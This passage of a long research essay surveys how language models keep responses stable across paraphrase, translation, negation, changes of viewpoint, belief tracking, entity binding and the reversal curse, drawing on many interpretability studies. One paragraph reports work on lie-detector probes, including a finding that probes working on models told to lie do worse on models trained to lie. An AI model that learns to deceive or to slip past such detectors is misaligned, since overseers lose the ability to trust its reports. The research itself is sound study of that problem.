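The accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 percentage points whether they were given no special instructions, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. The leading models scored 97% to 99% throughout, so any two sets of their answers could disagree on at most 6% of the questions. But the wording of the questions never changed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded its 262 prompts, each describing a situation that called for a decision, and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. This result concerns average rates, which can stay the same even if choices on individual prompts change.

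Searching for the worst paraphrase is a harsher test than using an arbitrary one. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. Stronger models made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but they still failed some questions when they had to answer every version correctly. Visual constancy also breaks down when someone designs a scene to defeat it, as in the Ames room.

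A model may understand a question even if it answers one wording of it incorrectly. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science, since a system can have an ability but fail to show it for unrelated reasons. Faghih and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that answers at least one wording correctly has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it. But testing more wordings also gives a model more chances to guess correctly.

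Faghih and colleagues had models write their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer much less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 44% to 45%. The paraphrases seem to have made GPT-3.5 more likely to guess without improving its understanding of the question.

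### The same concept in several languages

Translation changes the input more than most paraphrases do, since an English sentence and its Chinese version may have no tokens in common. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models share features across English, French and Chinese. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers can associate with a particular concept. When the researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language, many of the same features became active, including features for smallness and for opposites. Other features depended on the prompt's language.

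The researchers tested this account by replacing features. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. Some replacements worked only at about six times the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

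Representations shared across languages don't depend on English serving as a common code. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues describe earlier studies that read words off a model's middle layers and found mostly English ones, whatever the input language, which could mean that the model translates everything into English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this possibility by training models on different proportions of English. Shared representations formed even when no language dominated the training text.

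In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a model represents a concept separately from the language used to express it. They gave Llama 2 7B two translation tasks, such as "book" from German to Italian and "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied a hidden state from the "book" task into the "lemon" task and looked at which word the model predicted.

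The effect of copying the state at the end of the prompt depended on the layer. Up to layer 11, the model still predicted "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16, it predicted "lemon" in Italian, so only the language had changed. In later layers, it predicted "book" in Italian. Copying the states at the word to be translated made the model predict "book" in Chinese, changing the concept but not the output language.

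These results still allow for a separate representation of "book" in every language, with a separate route for translating each one. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden states for one concept over several languages. Suppose that the hidden state *h* for a word is the sum of a part *c* for the concept and a part *l* for the language. The average over *k* languages is then

mean *h* = *c* + (*l*₁ + … + *l*ₖ) / *k*

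Averaging a model's internal states for a concept across languages preserves the concept and blurs the differences between the languages. The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with this average than with a state from a single language. If each language had its own unrelated code for the concept, averaging would have garbled it. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such improvement, so the variety of languages must have helped. Perhaps each language's word has its own ambiguities, which the average removes. The benefit of averaging over languages also appeared in larger and newer models, including Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B.

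In the experiments, researchers could change a concept or the language expressing it without changing the other, so the model must separate the two. This is a form of discounting, like the way vision separates a surface's colour from the lighting. The model also keeps a record of the language, much as someone looking at a half-shaded cup sees the shadow as well as the cup's colour. A program that deleted every sign of the language could not then answer in French.

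Dumas and colleagues studied simple concepts, mostly ones that a single word can express. Whole sentences are harder because their meaning depends on how the words combine. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same concepts but are not paraphrases.

### When one word reverses the fact

Constancy also requires a response to change when its object changes. Adding "not" to "It is raining in Paris" alters the text much less than translating it into French does, but the new sentence describes the opposite weather.

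Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes for truth still work on negated statements. They trained the probes on hidden states from an early Llama model with 33 billion weights, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject that was not in the training set, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60% when the training set also included the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies.

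A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have been right about 18% of the time, since it would have been wrong on the negation of every statement it had previously classified correctly. The actual scores were roughly twice as high. The word "not" therefore seems to have affected what the probes detected, but it didn't reliably reverse their answers, as it should have if they were detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that usually accompanies truth.

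Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure was due more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. But they counted any score better than chance as a success, so the trend is more informative than the perfect result for the largest model. *Truth is Universal* reports a stronger result, a classifier that distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes trained on both ordinary and negated statements also worked on statements containing "and" or "or", though less consistently in Gemma 2 9B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

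Laubrock tested both the hidden states and the answers of the same models. The table shows how two pretrained models scored on negated statements about cities, before and after training on example responses. A score of 0 is chance, 4.54 is perfect, and a negative score means that a judge tends to rate false statements as truer than true ones.

| Model | What was measured | Pretrained | After training on examples |
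|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Answers | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Probe trained on statements without "not" | −1.28 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Answers | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Probe trained on statements without "not" | −1.43 | 3.05 |

In the pretrained models, the probe responded to whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the rest of the sentence, so it would rate "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes that Laubrock trained on negated statements scored 4.54 in both models at both stages. But every statement in that set contained "not", so a probe could have reached that score just by detecting a mismatch between the city and country. The change in the answers is better evidence that the models learned to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence.

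Laubrock also copied hidden states from the trained version of each model into its pretrained version. In OLMo 2, copying only the states for the statement at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. Training on examples therefore changed how this model represented a negated statement, not just how it answered. In Apertus, most of the improvement came from states at positions after the statement. Two other pretrained models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, judged the negated statements perfectly without further training.

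### What was said and what is so

Paraphrases of a sentence share a meaning even when the sentence is false and there is no fact for them to share. If Claire is lying, "It is raining in Paris" and "Il pleut à Paris" still mean the same thing. A model that responded in the same way to both might be tracking only what she said and not the weather. Views of a square table from different sides, by contrast, have no shared message that could stay the same if the table were round.

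Dumas and colleagues' results are open to the same objection. The state they moved from one task to another represents what "book" means, and no particular book was involved. Even a perfect separation of concept from language would not show whether the model keeps track of anything the words describe.

The best reply is that models also group sentences by whether they are true, even when their meanings are quite different. A good truth probe puts "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Scandium has the atomic number 21" on the same side, which paraphrase alone cannot explain because the sentences have little in common except their truth.

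*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how predicting text could produce such a grouping. In its artificial training data, each text contained two statements, and either both were true or both had random endings. A model could therefore use the truth of the first statement to decide how confidently to predict the second. A single-layer network learned to represent whether the first statement was true. This is a simple version of checking one of a writer's claims against a known fact before deciding whether to believe their report of rain.

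But "true" in this experiment only means that a statement has its usual ending. The network's only evidence was which endings normally followed which beginnings. Levinstein and Herrmann raise the same worry about real models, where a probe might detect that a statement is commonly believed or sounds like a textbook, rather than that it is true. On most lists of simple facts, these properties coincide with truth.

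von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three sets of examples in which truth tended to go with the absence of some other property, instead of its presence. Many existing probes turned out to follow the other property, such as how likely a response was or whether it complied with an instruction. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that probes which worked on models told to lie did much worse on models trained to lie. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Neither result shows that models fail to represent truth, but both weaken the case that existing probes have found it.

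A better experiment would vary the weather and the message separately. Suppose a context contains Claire's sentence and a reading from an automatic rain gauge, either 2 mm or 0 mm. A state that represents what Claire said should stay the same when the reading changes, while a state that represents the weather should change with the reading, whether she writes in English or French. A model could have both states, and would need both to judge Claire's honesty.

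A critic could object that the gauge's figure is just more text, and that the model is only comparing messages. Researchers could test this objection by collecting real messages from Paris and checking the model's states against rainfall records it had never received. Some writers would be lying or mistaken, and others would mention umbrellas or cancelled picnics without mentioning rain. If a hidden state matched the records better than the messages' literal claims did, its stability could not come from shared meaning alone. The model would still be wrong about a perfect lie, as a viewer at the peephole is about an Ames room.

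### Paraphrase and the five tests

The results on the five tests for constancy depend on whether the object is what a sentence means or the fact it reports.

| Test | Meaning as the object | Fact as the object |
|---|---|---|
| The input varies widely and the response stays the same | Strong for simple concepts across languages, weaker for answers to reworded questions | The same evidence, which cannot separate the fact from the meaning |
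| The system still registers the varying condition | Strong, since separate features track the language | The same evidence |
| The response changes when the object changes | Good for negation in the better models | Partial, since truth probes may follow what people commonly say |
| Errors are systematic | Mixed | Little evidence |
| The response follows something in the environment | Only if the meaning is what a writer intended | Unsettled |

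The result for errors is mixed because there are two kinds of failure. Overlooking "not" is systematic, and it resembles an illusion if most sentences that pair a city with a country do so because the city is in that country. A model that relied on this regularity would usually be right, but would go wrong when someone denied the connection. The changes of answer that Faghih and colleagues found have no such explanation so far. They would count as illusions only if they followed from some assumption about how people normally phrase questions, and if researchers could predict which paraphrase would mislead the model.

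## Stability across changes of perspective

Someone standing at the door of a room might write "The fireplace is on my left", while someone at the window opposite writes "The fireplace is on my right". Both can be correct about the same fireplace. The sentences are not paraphrases, since neither follows from the other, and a reader who ignored where the writers stood would think they disagreed. They describe the same object without expressing the same message, much as two views of a square table show the same table. A change of perspective is therefore closer to the visual case than a paraphrase is.

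### One room from two ends

Suppose the door is in the middle of the south wall and the window is directly opposite, 6 m away. Each writer faces into the room. The wall a writer means depends on the word and the writer's position together:

| Writer's position | "The fireplace is on my left" | "The fireplace is on my right" |
|---|---|---|
| At the door, facing north | West wall | East wall |
| At the window, facing south | East wall | West wall |

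Two writers facing each other from opposite ends of a room can use the same sentence, such as "the lamp is to the left of the sofa", to describe opposite layouts. A model that grouped sentences by wording alone would confuse these layouts. To represent the room correctly, it has to correct for the writer's position, as vision corrects for lighting.

Measurements work the same way. If something is *a* metres to the right of the writer at the door and *b* metres ahead, then for the writer at the window it is

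*a*′ = −*a* to the right and *b*′ = 6 − *b* ahead

A fireplace is 2 m to the left and 4 m ahead of the first writer, but 2 m to the right and 2 m ahead of the second. A reader who didn't know where the writer stood could not recover the layout, just as a viewer can't work out an object's height from its visual angle without knowing its distance.

A state that stays the same whether a room is described from the door or from the window can't be tracking the meaning of either description alone, whereas a state that stays the same across paraphrases could be tracking only the meaning they share. But the first state could still be tracking the room that the two texts describe together, even if that room doesn't exist, since a novelist could describe an imaginary room from both ends.

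### Readers of routes and surveys

People cope well with changes of perspective when they read. For *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, Taylor and Tversky (1992) wrote a route description and a survey description of each of four invented places, including a zoo and a small town called Etna. The route version described a tour, with phrases such as "on your left", while the survey version described the layout from above, using compass directions. Thirty students each read two texts of each kind without taking notes, then judged statements true or false and drew maps from memory.

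Taylor and Tversky tested students on statements that either repeated the text or required an inference. For example, the route version of Etna has the reader drive north and come to Maple Street on the left. One statement requiring an inference was that a driver going from the town hall to the gas station, which means driving south, passes Maple Street on the right. Students were as fast and accurate on inferences about routes as on inferences about the overall layout, whichever version they had read. Taylor and Tversky concluded that readers build the same mental model of a place from either kind of text. In a later experiment, students who studied maps instead of texts did about as well.

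The readers also kept some record of how they had learned the place. They did better on statements taken from the version they had read, and they tended to draw landmarks in the order the text mentioned them. Similarly, a person looking at a half-shaded cup sees both its colour and the shadow on it. Readers studied route descriptions for longer than survey descriptions, an average of 497 seconds against 365, and made about twice as many mistakes on the maps they drew from them, though the maps from both kinds of description were very accurate.

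The main finding is that students made equally good inferences from the two perspectives, but the absence of a difference is harder to establish than a difference. Students who expected to draw a map might also have made a special effort to picture the layout. In a fourth experiment, each student read only one text and did not know they would have to draw a map. Inferences from the two perspectives were still equally good.

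Ordinary writing is less tidy than these texts. In *Perspective in Spatial Descriptions*, Taylor and Tversky add a third kind, the gaze description, which fits the reports from the door and the window. They also find that people mix perspectives when describing a place. A language model's training data, if it consists of ordinary text, probably includes all three kinds of description, as well as mixtures of them.

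### Language models and spatial viewpoint

Jiang, Qin and Li's *SpatialText* (2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison with language models. They tested models on written descriptions of rooms in photographs, which gave positions relative to an observer or an object, by compass direction, or in both ways. On questions about where things were, DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model in their results, scored 89% with compass descriptions but only 43% with relative ones. The lower figure rests on 28 questions, and the two sets of questions differed, but the gap is very unlike what Taylor and Tversky found in people.

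When a question required a change of perspective, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86%. Seven smaller models scored between 31% and 66%, and guessing would give about 25%. Models tended to make the same mistake when a text described someone lying on their back with their head to the north. They put the person's left side to the west, when it is to the east. West would be correct for someone standing and facing north, or for anyone reading a map with north at the top. The mistake is like an illusion if the models assume a usual way of facing. Jiang and colleagues think the models are only pairing words that often occur together, which would make the mistake more like confusing "Polish" with "polish".

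*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler task. The model reads a description of what is in front of it, followed by several left or right turns and what it sees after each one except the last. It then has to say what it sees after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if it has not faced that way before. People got every question right. All the models received only text in this task, but some had also been trained on images.

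| Model | Trained on images | Correct after 2 turns | Correct after 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | No | 81% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | Yes | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, with reasoning | Yes | 98% | 96% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3 32B scored 56% after five turns, so reasoning made it worse on the longest problems. The researchers allowed only 1,024 tokens, which may have cut the model's reasoning short, though Qwen3-VL did well under the same limit. Training on images generally helped, although the test contained no images, so a strong score may not come only from what a model has learned from text.

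Results on harder tests are mixed. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, turned visual scenes into detailed text. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73% on questions that required someone else's point of view, slightly above the human score of 71%. But it scored below humans on consistency between views (51% against 75%) and mental rotation (45% against 68%).

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, report a much sharper drop. They tested thirteen models in eight languages on descriptions of simulated houses. Among the models that could reliably answer basic questions about objects, none scored half as well on viewpoint questions in any language. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on the basic questions and about 25% on the viewpoint questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its viewpoint score by 32 percentage points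 but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 16.

The people Pan and colleagues tested scored zero on the viewpoint questions in every language, so these low scores don't show that models lack an ability people have. The study had only a few participants per language, they could not take notes, and a skipped question counted as wrong. Pan and colleagues attribute these zeros to the limits of working memory. Yang and colleagues' task is a fairer comparison, because people found it easy. Even there, the models tested are well behind the best available in late 2026, so their failures are better evidence of how the ability can break down than of how good it now is.

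### How models represent a viewpoint

A model may answer wrongly because it failed to compute which way it was facing, or because it computed the direction but didn't use it. Yang and colleagues used probes on the hidden states to try to distinguish these cases. The probes recovered the direction and size of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, as expected, since the text states both. They were less accurate for the direction the model was facing after the turn, which has to be computed. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, information about that direction built up over the first 20 layers and then faded.

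The researchers next replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with outputs from a version of the text in which the last turn was in the opposite direction. Only a few heads, mostly in the later layers, had much effect on the answer. One attended to all the candidate answers, and others attended to the chosen one. Another made the answer "unknown" more likely, and disabling it cut the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%.

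Yang and colleagues conclude that the model represents which direction it is facing but fails to connect that direction with the object seen there. This may be part of the explanation, but the probes for direction were far from perfect, so some of the errors could begin earlier, when the model represents the wrong direction.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, probed the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B, which was not trained on images. On English texts, the probes accounted for 37% of the variation in objects' relative positions and 40% of the variation in coordinates after a series of moves, but almost none of the variation in orientation after a change of perspective. The model's answers to the questions about orientation were also close to chance. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models trained on images represent orientation better.

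Other models fail to use information they represent. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Emu3 identified whether a described walk ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 90% accuracy. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 67%. Emu3 itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same problems correctly.

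A model trained on the right kind of route can also form something like a survey. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on different walks through a grid. One model trained on exploratory walks formed a map in its hidden states, from which a probe could recover 93% of the variation in coordinates. Models trained on shortest paths did not form such a clear map. One of them had nearly identical states for places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid, a confusion that would swap the two sides of the room with the fireplace.

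### "Yesterday", "I" and "you"

Words such as "yesterday", "I" and "you" depend on a standpoint in the same way as "left". Linguists call them indexicals. An engineer might write "I'll close the bridge tomorrow" on Sunday and "I closed the bridge yesterday" on Tuesday. Both messages put the closure on Monday, because

day of the event = day of writing + shift

where the shift is 1 for "tomorrow" and −1 for "yesterday". If the engineer sent the second message on Friday instead, the same words would put the closure on Thursday.

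Pronouns swap when the speaker changes, much as "left" and "right" swap for two people facing each other. If Claire writes to her brother, "I left my umbrella at your flat", he can confirm it by replying, "You left your umbrella at my flat". Every pronoun has changed, but both sentences describe the same umbrella in the same flat.

Tversky (1991) notes that the contrast between routes and surveys also applies to descriptions of time. A diary follows events as the writer reaches them, while a timeline sets them all out by date. There is much less evidence on how language models represent time than on how they represent space, but the same kind of experiment would work for both. Researchers could vary a message's date and wording separately, then check whether a hidden state changes with the day of the event or with the word "yesterday".

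A chatbot has a standpoint of its own as a participant in the conversation. When Claire types "You told me it would stay dry", "you" refers to the chatbot, even though it has no location in Paris. Its position in time is less definite, and it can't work out which day Claire means by "yesterday" unless something in the context gives the date.

### What a character knows

Two people in the same room can also differ in what they know about it. If Bob doesn't see Carla fill a cup with coffee, a reader has to remember both that the cup contains coffee and that Bob doesn't know this.

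Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models track characters' beliefs, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character could not know. Some versions include a sentence specifying whether one character can see what the other is doing.

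The model appears to label characters, objects and drinks by their order in the story. Suppose Bob pours beer first and Carla pours coffee second, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. In a second story, Carla comes first and pours tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the hidden state at the end of the second story's prompt into the same position in the first. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the state evidently carried something like "the first drink" and not yet "tea". After layer 56, the same operation produced "tea". They call this mechanism a lookback because the model uses a stored label to go back and retrieve information.

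In another intervention, the researchers took the hidden states for the sentence about visibility from a story in which one character could watch the other, and put them into a story in which that character could not. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model therefore represents who can see whom separately from what is in the containers, and combines the two when it answers. This matches discounting quite well, since the drink stays the same while a character's access to it varies.

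The researchers used only 80 stories per experiment, all short and built to a pattern. The model had answered all of them correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds but not how often. The labels also depend on the order in which characters appear, so Carla gets a different label if she comes first instead of second. This causes no problem within one story, but a model that knew her only as "the second character" would need other information to recognise her in another story.

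### A viewpoint of one's own

When a person walks from the door to the window, the fireplace that was on their left is now on their right. When a model reads reports written from those two places, only the writers have positions, so the fireplace is not to the model's left or right, or at any distance from it. In a passage that *Hearing it rain* quotes, Millikan concedes that human hearers lose something similar, saying that information about "relations to self" has dropped out.

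This loss arguably matters for objectivity as Burge understands it. A creature that moves has to separate changes caused by its own movement from changes in the things around it, and in doing so it treats those things as independent of itself. For a reader, the writer at the door is just another item in the room, like the fireplace, so working out the layout from the writer's position looks more like solving a geometry problem than like distinguishing oneself from the world.

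One reply is that it is enough for the model to discount someone's viewpoint, even if that viewpoint is not its own. Colour constancy supports this, because vision has to separate the colour of a surface from the lighting in the room, even though the lighting is not part of the viewer's standpoint. The lighting matters because it affects the light reaching the eye, and the writer's position likewise affects the tokens reaching the model. A person looking at two photographs of the room also allows for where the camera was, without having stood in either place.

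This reply is convincing about constancy, but it does not restore the missing information. "Two metres to my left and four metres ahead" gives a direction and a distance, which is more than Burge thinks the salmon gets from a smell. But both are relative to the writer, so the reader could not use them to find the fireplace. Cohen stresses that constancy makes effective action possible, and a reader can act on a described layout only after working out where they are in it.

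Having a viewpoint within a place affects what people learn about it. Taylor and Tversky cite a study in which people who had walked through a place were better at judging distances along a route and turning to face things out of sight, while people who had studied a map were better at judging straight-line distances. But both groups had learned about the same place, so people could represent it without walking through it.

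A text-only model can have a viewpoint if its own actions determine what it reads next. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated rooms that a model explores by choosing to move, turn or look. In the text version, the model reads, for example, that a chair is near and to the front left. If it turns, the next report changes, much as a person's view changes when they turn their head.

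The researchers also moved or turned some objects after the model had explored the rooms. Models sometimes kept to the old layout even after observing the new one, so their account of the room stayed stable when it should have changed. This problem was worse with images but also occurred with text. A closer test of the parallel with vision would be to move a chair while the model was turning and see whether it could tell how much of the change in the next report came from its own turning.

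## Stability across different names for the same thing

A story about a room might mention "an armchair", then "the old thing by the window", then "it". To follow the story, a reader has to connect all three expressions with one chair, usually using clues in the text. Recognizing that two established names belong to one thing is a separate task. The ancient Greeks called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, and both turned out to be the planet Venus. A reader can't learn from "Hesperus is bright tonight" alone that the sentence is also about Phosphorus.

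Following a thing through a text resembles watching a friend walk through a crowd. Her outline changes and other people sometimes hide her, but the viewer goes on seeing one person, partly because her path is continuous. This kind of perceptual constancy doesn't supply the knowledge that Hesperus (the evening star) is Phosphorus (the morning star). People could see both clearly and took them for two until astronomy showed that they were one. A model that fails to connect two established names may therefore lack a piece of knowledge rather than a constancy.

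### Attaching facts to the right person

A reader following two people through a text has to attach each fact to the right person. Researchers call this binding, a term from psychology, where it describes how someone who sees a green square and a blue circle connects each colour with the right shape. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in an early Llama model with 30 billion weights. They typically gave the model a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in.

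They proposed that the model adds an abstract label, which they call a binding ID, to its hidden states for each person and each country:

*h*(Alice) = Alice + *p*₁ and *h*(France) = France + *c*₁

*h*(Bob) = Bob + *p*₂ and *h*(Thailand) = Thailand + *c*₂

The labels *p*₁ and *c*₁ are different lists of numbers, but the model treats them as a pair. To answer a question about Bob, it searches for the country whose label is paired with Bob's.

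Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the labels. They estimated the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ from many texts, then added it to Alice's hidden state and subtracted it from Bob's, without changing the text itself. If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and swapping the countries' labels as well should restore the original answers. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the original text.

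| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy stayed at 97% or higher when random vectors replaced the labels, so the disturbance alone did not cause the errors. The last row is the most convincing evidence, because two changes that each ruined the answers on its own cancelled out when combined.

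*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later found that part of the hidden state encodes the order in which a text introduces things, and that changing this part affects binding. The label in the stories about Bob and Carla's drinks may therefore be something like "the second person mentioned".

Order works well for two or three people but poorly for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used pairs of texts to find out what else models rely on. One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what that state carries:

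| What the copied state carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| "The second pair" | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

All three effects appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. For the first and last pairs in a list of 20, the models relied almost entirely on position. In the middle of the list, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many other answers came from neighbouring pairs, much as a viewer tracking one of several identical balls may confuse it with another that passes close by. The name and the pointer partly made up for this. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put long filler text between the pairs, the name had less influence and the information about position became even less precise, which may help explain why models lose track of details in the middle of long texts.

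Labels that don't depend on particular words seem to come from varied training data. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall" (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, 2026). Swapping the labels produced the other person's attribute every time if any word could serve as either a person or an attribute during training, but only 44% of the time if each word always had the same role. A plain network without attention also developed such labels.

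These experiments mostly test whether a model keeps people apart, but coreference also requires recognizing the same person under different names. The text and the question both use the name "Alice". Questions such as "Who loves pie?" come closer to testing this, because they identify Ann by a description. A fuller test would describe Alice as a dentist and Bob as a baker, then ask where the dentist lives. Researchers could check whether the state for "the dentist" carries Alice's label, and whether replacing it with Bob's label changes the model's answer to Bangkok. The same check would work for pronouns such as "she".

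### The reversal curse

Binding labels last only as long as the context. Models use facts learned in training, which are stored in their weights, much less flexibly. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the best-known example, in which a model learns that A is B but can't say that B is A. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they invented celebrities, paired names and descriptions at random, and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the description first, a model was no more likely to produce her name than a random name.

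The same problem can occur with real people. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence with "is" can be reversed. "Daphne Barrington is a director" doesn't imply that any given director is Daphne Barrington. But only one person directed the invented film, so the training sentence states an identity, and a reader who understood it that way could name the film given the director, or the director given the film.

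The failure seems to come from word order more than from misunderstanding the relation. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. People may have a milder version of the problem. Someone who has learned French vocabulary only from French to English can find it hard to translate from English to French.

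Ordinary training still produces the curse in 2026, but several remedies work at least partly. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions and on some in only one, then tested those in reverse. Next-token prediction scored close to zero. Masking, in which the model has to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, did much better:

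| Facts | Gemma 3 4B with masking | BERT-Large, built for masking |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | 45.0% | 86.4% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 16.7% | 60.2% |

Both models scored 0% when the researchers never hid the word that the reversed question asked for. The models therefore needed practice at producing that word to succeed, even though they never saw the test fact in reverse.

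Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the successful models stored one fact or two. If "A is B" and "B is A" shared a single representation, the hidden states for the two questions should be more alike than those for unrelated facts. The states for the two questions were far apart in both models, and in Gemma a probe could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between unrelated facts. This is some evidence that the models stored two facts, but the states were recorded when the model was about to produce different names, so they might differ even if both drew on a single stored fact. Correct answers alone would not settle the question, because a person with two unconnected notes, one filed under Barrington and one under the film, could answer both questions without noticing that the notes were about the same woman.

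Another remedy is to train on sentences that would teach a person nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added such sentences to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". A model with a billion weights then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. They also proved a version of the result for a one-layer network. When trained only on facts about husbands, the network gives every candidate wife the same score. The added sentences change which solution training settles on, so that the correct wife scores highest. The proof assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it only partly explains what happens in a full-sized model.

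In at least some cases, a model has the seemingly missing fact but has trouble retrieving it in one direction. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, gave four models lists of 64 names and had them choose the child of a given parent. Scoring each name by how well the parent's name followed "{child}'s parent is" picked a true child 88% of the time when the other names on the list were random. Scoring the child's name after "{parent}'s child is" picked one at most 75% of the time, even after correcting for common names. For facts about famous parents, the second method did better. Mary Lee Pfeiffer, by contrast, appears in text mainly because of her son, so a model is likely to retrieve her name from his.

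### A fact learned under one name

Taugrés and Saski Baskonia are names for the same Spanish basketball team, so a model that learned of a win under one name should be able to report it under the other. Few researchers have tested this directly. According to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), tests of factual knowledge generally use one default name for the subject of each question, and the effect of using its other names remains unstudied.

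*LMEnt* (2025) traced whether training text referred to people and things by a full name, an alias such as "the 47th president" or a pronoun, and found indirect evidence that this affects which facts a model learns. But knowledge can pass from one name to another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on meaningless aliases, and it made some use of new aliases when it answered questions about the famous people they stood for.

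Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, looked at hidden states instead of answers. They measured whether different mentions of one person, place or team formed a cluster of their own, and how this depended on how unlike the names were:

*D* = letters to change / letters in the longer name

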